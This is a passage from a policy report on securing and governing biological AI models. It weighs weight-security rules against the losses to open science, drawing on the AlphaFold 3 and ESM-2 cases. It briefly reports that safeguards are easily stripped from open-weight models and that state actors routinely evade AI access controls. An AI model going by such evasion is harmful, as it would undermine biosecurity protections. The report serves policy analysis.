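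A model hub could refuse to host certain models or make users register, but it can do little to enforce its terms once someone has downloaded the file. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes tests in which researchers found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from open-weight general-purpose models. A developer rejected by one hub can also release a model through another hub or a personal website. Hubs would be more useful for detecting releases, since a regulator could search them for models that a grant or licence required its holder to keep private.

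Developers have also made promises of their own. In March 2024 a group of protein designers published a statement called *Responsible AI x Biodesign*. *AI and biosecurity*, by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, summarised it later that year: the signatories agreed to develop ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities, to test models before release, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The passage that comes closest to addressing security says developers should limit access to and distribution of systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks".

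That promise covers sharing, and doesn't commit anyone to a level of protection against theft or to keeping the weights off a shared cluster. It also takes effect only after someone, most likely the developer, has identified a risk. Nobody inspects or penalises signatories, so a broken promise would come to light only if a colleague noticed and complained. Two and a half years later, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. Some of those developers may never have signed, which is a common problem with pledges.

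### Proposals for mandatory rules

Bloomfield and colleagues, most of them from Johns Hopkins and Stanford, wanted governments to go further than the pledge. They argued that academics are under pressure to publish quickly, rarely have biosecurity expertise and have no standard way to assess risk. Society does not rely on voluntary ethics to protect people in medical experiments or to contain live Ebola virus, and they saw no reason to treat the most advanced biological models differently.

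They proposed a law that would apply whoever paid for the research. A federal agency would evaluate a narrow class of models before release, starting from a presumption in favour of openness, and could require safety measures such as API access. The class would have two parts:

- models trained with very large amounts of computing, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological data;
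- models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data that are not widely available, such as new measurements linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread.

No biological model with a published training size comes near the first threshold. The second part is much better targeted because it would cover a small academic model trained on unpublished measurements, the kind of model a state would find hard to rebuild.

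The proposal covers release but does not require protection against theft. On its own, it could make theft easier. If an evaluation took three months, a group that had planned to publish immediately would have to keep its weights private during that time, on whatever machine it had. Any law of this kind should therefore require the group to secure the model while it waits, and the evaluation agency would need a secure place to run its tests.

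Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, concentrated on theft. They studied American security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, hospitals, electricity networks and payment cards, among others, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry. They then described four options for a government:

- **A law enforced by a regulator.** This could set the strictest standards, including protection against states, and would cover every developer of high-risk models. It would also be the most burdensome.
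- **Authorisation for federal use.** Agencies would buy AI only from developers with approved security, so developers who don't sell to the government could ignore it.
- **Certification by an industry body.** Companies would write and enforce the rules themselves, and anyone could decline to join.
- **Self-regulation with government help.** Developers could use government services such as intelligence briefings, staff vetting and penetration tests, in which friendly experts try to break in.

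The researchers designed these options for frontier AI companies, and the middle two make little sense for a university laboratory, which has no product to sell to a federal agency and no industry body that could punish it. Even the electricity and card-payment bodies depend on powers that a government authorised, according to Mitch and colleagues. The last option would not bind any laboratory, but it would suit a cooperative one well, since no university can vet staff as thoroughly as the state can.

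The remaining option is legislation. In their illustration, a restructured Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would run the regime. Developers would register models, file security plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and government staff would test developers' defences. The sample rules place models trained with more than 10^26 operations in the top tier and those between 10^23 and 10^26 in the middle one. Evo 2 would fall in the middle tier if the law counted it as general-purpose, but the ten-person group's model is below that tier's threshold by a factor of almost 30. Legislators adapting the plan to biology would have to replace the tiers.

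Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that security regimes tend to favour large organisations. Many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees report that the rules for handling classified information and defence data keep them out of government work. The government has responded with free advice and courses, which help a founder understand the requirements but do not pay for a specialist.

The federal security programme for chemical sites is a better model for small laboratories. Officials set the results that each site had to achieve and worked with it on a plan. If a company couldn't use one measure, it could propose another that worked as well. Under similar rules, a laboratory with a single locked room could argue for a much smaller security team than RAND's benchmarks suggest. But Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2023, which shows the risk of basing a permanent obligation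 on a temporary law.

Someone also has to check that laboratories comply. The US health department relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own data security and seldom audited them. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures. The Belfer Center proposes that the government license private auditors to enforce safeguards on frontier AI models. The same auditors might inspect biology laboratories, though few firms would start a business to serve only five clients.

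Technical records could make checking easier. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes records of how scientists designed a biological sequence, signed by the computer's hardware so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. The paper is mainly for DNA manufacturers, which can't easily tell whether a customer's sequence came from a harmless project. A similar record could prove that a group trained its model on an approved machine, but it would not show what a thief did with a stolen copy. Berke and colleagues consider the technology ready and expect the main obstacles to be missing governance, uneven burdens on researchers, and institutions that lack the staff to read the records.

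### RAND's nine measures

The most recent broad proposal treats weight security as a small part of a larger defence. In August 2026 RAND (2026) published a strategy by Steph Guerra and colleagues against large biological attacks that use AI. It has nine measures:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems.
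- One expands the screening of orders and customers for biological materials.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
- Three deter attacks, through early warning, better means of identifying the attacker and a rapid response to outbreaks.

Guerra is particularly concerned about open tools and data from universities and research institutes. Drug companies already restrict much of what they make because it is proprietary, she told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. She wants large new projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can use the most sensitive datasets.

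Her team is less hopeful about keeping states out. Its takeaways, reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, include the judgement that well-resourced groups such as states "might be immune to access controls". Such groups would have to be deterred by what they expect to lose by attacking. Some evidence from language models supports this pessimism. Bettelheim and Owens quote a September 2026 Anthropic assessment which found that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls" for biological research.

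Neither source shows that SL4 would fail, since evading a user check is different from breaking into an isolated room, but both weaken the case for spending most of a biosecurity budget on SL4. If a state can get similar help from an open model, or by posing as a customer, then money may do more good spent on detecting outbreaks than on guards. Outbreak detection would also protect people against natural epidemics and attackers who never stole anything. This view is compatible with a binding rule for a handful of hard-to-rebuild models, but not with one that covers hundreds.

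RAND also warns that several of the nine measures become less effective if the United States acts alone. Bloomfield and colleagues found that researchers in the United States had contributed to 58% of 59 publications on biological models and to 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing, while researchers in China had contributed to 14% of the publications. Those figures date from 2024, and China has a much larger share of the models in Epoch AI's newer database. An American law would still reach many of the largest projects, but covering a European partner with a copy of the weights would require a matching rule in the partner's country.

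In the United States, the most practical first step is to add model training to the July 2026 grant policy, since agencies can do that without Congress. A law could then extend the same duties to start-ups and privately funded institutes. In Europe, a funder could use the security review that Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, already gives to applications. Governments would have to negotiate any agreement with China, because American grant offices and journals cannot send inspectors to Chinese universities.

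| Lever | US university | US start-up | European institute | Chinese university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US grant conditions | Strong for federal projects; partial for others | Only with federal money | Only as a partner on a US award | Very little; US policy restricts work with designated countries |
| Current AI laws | No | No, at the usual size and revenue | No, if the model is solely for research | No, unless it offers a large model to the public |
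| US export controls | Mostly exempt if it intends to publish | Could cover private weights if a new control listed them | Could restrict onward transfer of US weights | Could block transfers to it, but not secure its own models |
| A new US licensing law | Yes | Yes | No; needs EU or national law | No; needs Chinese law |
| Journals and model hubs | At publication, after training | Only if it publishes | At publication, after training | Only through international journals and hubs |
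| Voluntary pledges | If it signs, with no inspection | If it signs, with no inspection | If it signs, with no inspection | If it signs, with no inspection |

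## What open science would lose

Any rule that stops a developer from publishing weights also stops other scientists from using them. Those scientists might have built on the model, checked its results, refereed the paper, joined the project from abroad or learned the field by working with the model. Nobody has added up these losses for biological AI models. The closest measurement comes from the Select Agent Program, under which research on dangerous pathogens continued but cost far more per paper.

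### The 58 models built on ESM-2

Developers built 253 of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database by fine-tuning an existing model. The most common base is ESM-2, a protein language model with open weights, which developers used for 58 of them. ProtBERT is the base for 15, and AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2 for seven each, so these four account for about a third of the fine-tuned models. Typical projects predict what a protein does, where other molecules bind to it or how a mutation would affect it.

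If ESM-2's developers had kept it closed, the 58 groups would have had to choose another base model or train their own. A substitute the size of the ten-person group's model would cost about $8,300 in processor time, so the 58 groups could each have trained one for less than $500,000 in total. But many groups that can fine-tune a model have never run a training job that lasts for weeks, so a few would probably have built an open substitute while the rest waited. The 58 models appeared over roughly 17 months, or three to four a month, so a six-month wait would have delayed about 20 projects.

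Hosted access to ESM-2 with fine-tuning would have suited projects that only needed to train the model on new examples, but not those that wanted to replace part of the network or join it to another program. Rivera (2025) objects to hosted access partly for this reason in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research group. Epoch AI's figures do not show how many of the 58 were of each kind.

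Hosting would also take 22% of a $500,000 annual grant. One processor running all year at $2.50 an hour costs about $22,000, and half of a specialist's time costs another $90,000. The 58 derived models would all depend on that one host, so a shutdown like UK Biobank's would stop them on the same day.

Release on request would have delayed researchers the least. When Google DeepMind began giving out AlphaFold 3's weights this way, approval took two to three days, according to a mailing-list post, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024). Researchers lose more later, when they want to share what they have built. *Blitz* (2026) presents a method for speeding up structure prediction and applies it to AlphaFold 3 and to an open model, Boltz-2. The team plans to release the Boltz-2 version openly but will not share the AlphaFold 3 version, and anyone who wants to run the team's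 AlphaFold 3 code must get the weights from Google.

The same could happen to models built on ESM-2 under NTI's framework, because ESM-2 closely resembles the framework's example of a Level 2 model. Carter and Butchello propose that the licence at that level allow sharing only with identifiable, legitimate users. Each of the 58 groups would then have to check its own users, or publish only its changes and send people elsewhere for the base model.

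However, simple registration doesn't have to discourage reuse. Scientists must register with an institutional email address and accept terms of use to get virus sequences from the GISAID database. Developers still used GISAID to train 38 of the models in Epoch AI's database, making it the fourth most popular source of training data.

### AlphaFold 3 without its code

On 8 May 2024, *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the model's code or weights. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs instead offered a free web server, limited to ten predictions a day and to non-commercial work. Users could choose only from a fixed list of small molecules, so they could not test one of the paper's main claims, that the model works on new drug candidates. The paper's supplement described the algorithms in pseudocode, which outlines a program but cannot be run on a computer.

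Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who refereed the paper, had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, he told the editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake, and *Nature* then published the revised paper without letting him review it.

He and nine colleagues protested in a letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that scientists could neither verify the claims nor use the model on a large scale, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. After more than 500 people had signed, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The letter had over 1,000 signatures by the end of May.

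The daily limit shows most clearly what users lost. A study of 10,000 protein combinations would have taken one account 1,000 days, or 500 days after the developers raised the limit to 20. A cell biologist interested in two or three proteins would hardly have noticed the limit, as Dunbrack acknowledged. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) called the complaint ridiculous, because a dozen students could together run 7,000 structures a month. Sharing the work across accounts would have helped honest users, but it also shows that a per-account limit does little to stop a determined user.

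Commercial interests explain the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 better than security does. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers biosecurity when it decides whether a paper needs open code. But GEN reported that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* quotes a *Nature* news story in which the company described the server as a balance between research access and commercial protection. The case is therefore good evidence of what other scientists lose when a developer withholds a model, but it doesn't show that the secrecy made anyone safer.

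### How long AlphaFold 3 stayed exclusive

Other developers began rebuilding the model almost at once. The table gives the terms on which each version first became available.

| Date | Release | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 server | Non-commercial, ten predictions a day |
| August 2024 | HelixFold3 | Code and weights, non-commercial |
| October 2024 | Chai-1 | Weights and code to run it, commercial use allowed (Apache 2.0) |
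| 11 November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 code and weights | Non-commercial; weights on request |
| November 2024 | Protenix | Code and weights, non-commercial |
| 20 November 2024 | Boltz-1 | Code and weights, commercial use allowed (MIT licence) |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenFold3 preview | Commercial use allowed (Apache 2.0) |

Scientists had a rough substitute for AlphaFold 3 after about three months and one that companies could use after about five. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) reported accuracy on a par with AlphaFold 3 in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, and they also released their training data. Their preprint appeared 196 days after the AlphaFold 3 paper and nine days after Google released the weights.

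The copies did not match the original in every respect. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) still rates AlphaFold 3 as better at predicting structures, although the Boltz models have useful features that it lacks. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* also ranks Boltz-2 slightly behind AlphaFold 3. One reason, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, is that some of the original developers' technical choices never appeared in the code or the paper. OpenFold3 was also late. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* expected it by the end of 2024, but even the preview arrived about ten months after that.

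This rebuilding took time that the scientists could have spent on something new, but it also produced models that drug companies were free to use. Five companies agreed to train OpenFold3 on their private data and combine the results without showing one another the data. Each company has between 4,000 and 8,000 pairs of proteins and drug-like molecules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, helped to build OpenFold3, according to the OpenFold Consortium. The national laboratories that a government wants to guard sensitive models may therefore also be helping to build open ones.

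With its weights private, AlphaFold 3 stayed exclusive for about half a year before a close equivalent was freely available. But the people who rebuilt it had detailed pseudocode and public training data. A model trained on unpublished measurements could stay exclusive for much longer, and other scientists would have to do without it all that time. The models most worth guarding are therefore also the hardest for other scientists to replace.

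### Checking a model and refereeing the paper

Outsiders waited 187 days for AlphaFold 3's weights and could not properly check the published results until then. For the earlier AlphaFold2, Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University made a version that anyone could retrain. The group found that it could predict the rough shape of one common protein structure after training only on another. But Stephanie Wankowicz, who led the protest letter, concluded from the same work that AlphaFold2 memorises structures it has seen and uses them to predict similar ones. Scientists can debate which view is right because they have a model to experiment on.

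Giving researchers a model's weights on request restores much of what open science would lose. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) used AlphaFold 3 weights obtained under Google's terms to test whether the model's results were reproducible on different kinds of processor. Its inputs, outputs and code are published, but a reader who wants to repeat the test must also apply to Google for the weights.

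Refereeing is easier to protect because a paper has only a few referees. Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted hosting platforms to give referees the full model when they need it. Most journals and many funders also require authors to make data and tools openly available, which is a greater difficulty. Several interviewees described negotiating with publishers over which parts of their work they could release fully and which needed more careful handling. A small group with no reputation would have little leverage in such negotiations.

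*Science* has already accepted a compromise by publishing Microsoft's study of gaps in DNA-order screening with tiered access to the sensitive data and tools. The researchers set up that access with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. In its slides on *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models*, NTI asks publishers to write such intermediate options into their policies. That would help academics more than case-by-case exceptions, which tend to favour authors whose papers a journal badly wants. AlQuraishi accused *Nature* of holding companies to a lower standard than universities. A security exemption should apply to companies and universities on the same terms, and referees should still be able to run the model.

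### Students and promotion committees

Seven of the group's ten members are graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and most of them will need another job within a few years. Public code and weights let future employers see what they can do. If the group's model stays in a guarded room, they may have only a paper describing it, and perhaps a reference from the professor, to show employers.

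Professors also have a career incentive to release their models openly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (9 February 2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion and tenure committees, praises NTI's framework but says it overlooks incentives. Committees reward publications, open code and open weights, and it took years to persuade them to count software at all. The academic wrote that most would still not regard a "managed access release" as a meaningful contribution. A hosted service also has to be maintained for years, so academic laboratories may never adopt the recommendations.

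This is one academic's experience, but the incentive seems real, and a funder could address it at little cost by paying for the hosting and giving the developers a formal record of the model's risk level, test results and approved users. A promotion committee could read that record as evidence of impact, though it would still need to decide to count it. The prevailing effort is to reward openness instead. Carstens, in *New Initiative Incentivizes Open Research*, describes a large coalition of universities that is trying to make hiring and promotion reward open research.

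Students also need models to practise on. A class of 30 that spent ten days working with a model in the shared facility described earlier would use 300 desk-days, more than the model's ten developers would use in a year. First-year students would also struggle with NTI's user checks, because they would have few publications to show at Level 3 and no specific project to name at Level 4. As long as most models stay open, a teacher can avoid these problems by choosing an open one.

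### Mixed teams and poorer countries

Almost three in ten biological models are cross-border projects, and a check on individuals can hold up a whole team. If each of ten researchers has a 5% chance of failing a nationality or affiliation check, or of waiting too long for an answer, the chance that at least one is blocked or delayed is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The team could carry on, but the missing researcher might be the only one who understands the experimental data.

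Affiliation checks also divide teams within a country. Under Google's non-commercial terms, for example, a university group can't simply share AlphaFold 3's weights with a start-up it works with. Boltz-1's licence has no such restriction.

Affiliation checks also tend to favour established institutions over newer ones in poorer countries. The early signatories of the AlphaFold 3 letter included scientists at institutions in Ghana, Iran, Tunisia and Uruguay. An American host might need to look up some of those institutions, and sanctions could prevent it from serving the Iranian ones. Rivera adds that academic developers have no particular skill in judging which applicants to trust, so leaving this to them could make access even less equal.

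But open weights are of little use to someone who can't run them. Carter and Butchello distinguish a model's openness from its accessibility, and several of their interviewees cited Galaxy, a web platform for biological data analysis, as a service that brings tools to more people. A hospital laboratory with a slow internet connection and no graphics processors would gain more from a free server than from a file of weights.

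A computational group with more skill than money might prefer having the weights to using a server. Ten hours of fine-tuning on a rented processor costs about $25, and the group can then keep and adapt the result. Developers of ordinary models can satisfy both kinds of user by publishing the weights and also running a server. They have to choose only when a model's weights must stay private. In that case, the host should offer free access, have a person review refusals, and budget for both.

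### The EBRC white paper

Rivera makes the fullest case against access controls from the scientists' side. He argues that developers can't sensibly restrict a tool until security experts specify which threats worry them. Until then, nobody can say which tools need restrictions, who should manage the restrictions or which users to admit. He adds that restrictions would make models harder to improve and peer-review, and that most academic groups couldn't afford to run them. He concludes that managed access is "not the most appropriate control" for current tools and would probably impede legitimate science more than it improved security.

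Rivera doesn't rule it out for later models. He thinks it is better to stop a threat at the design stage than to wait, though some protein designers argue that a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it. He wants federal agencies to define which capabilities are dangerous, and he wants the Department of Energy's national laboratories to prepare to host high-risk models with tiered access. For sensitive data he recommends the "passport" used by All of Us, an American health-research programme, which screens and trains each user once rather than for every project.

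Part of his objection has weakened since September 2025, because developers can now consult the misuse scenarios in the Global Risk Index and NTI's framework. But the underlying measurements are still scarce. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, sees little published work that directly tests what biological models can do. She also expects academic developers to resist closed models but be more willing to adopt a culture of responsibility, including safety practices.

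Rivera's argument about cost is strong against a rule that requires every laboratory to check its own users. It is much weaker against a publicly funded facility for a few models, which is close to what he proposes himself.

### Five models or the whole field

The losses depend mostly on how many models a regime covers. The table compares protecting five models with restricting every new one. It assumes that developers keep releasing about 840 models a year, the recent rate, that each model has its own paper with three referees, and that each protected group has seven trainees.

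| Loss | Five protected models | Every new model restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Small, if none is a widely used base | About 180 fine-tuned models a year would need permission or an older open base |
| Reproducibility | Outsiders test five models by appointment | Outsiders need permission to test 840 models a year |
| Peer review | 15 referees to admit | Up to 2,500 referees to admit each year |
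| International collaboration | One or two teams affected | About 240 teams a year affected |
| Training of students | Teachers use other models | Teachers have only older models |
| Careers | About 35 trainees without public weights to show | Most trainees in the field |

Restricting all models would harm open science gradually. Developers could keep building on ESM-2 for some years because nobody can recall it, but their work would fall further behind as newer base models stayed closed. NTI's framework avoids most of this harm because NTI expects few models to fall under Levels 3 and 4. Its weak point is Level 2, where a light check would apply to the general models that other developers reuse most. An official who wants to protect only a handful of models against states could leave those general models open, since their weights would rarely meet the three tests for state-grade security.

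The losses from protecting five models would be small in total but very unevenly spread. Models trained on detailed measurements of viruses are also the ones that vaccine and antiviral researchers most want, and several of the five might matter to a single scientist in that field. A regime should pay for hosted fine-tuning and quick admission for these users, and for enough staff to check their results.

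Restrictions on a model's weights should also end once they no longer achieve anything. A funder could check every six months whether an open model had caught up with a protected one, and release the protected model's weights if it had. With AlphaFold 3, the check after Boltz-1 appeared would probably have ended the restriction.
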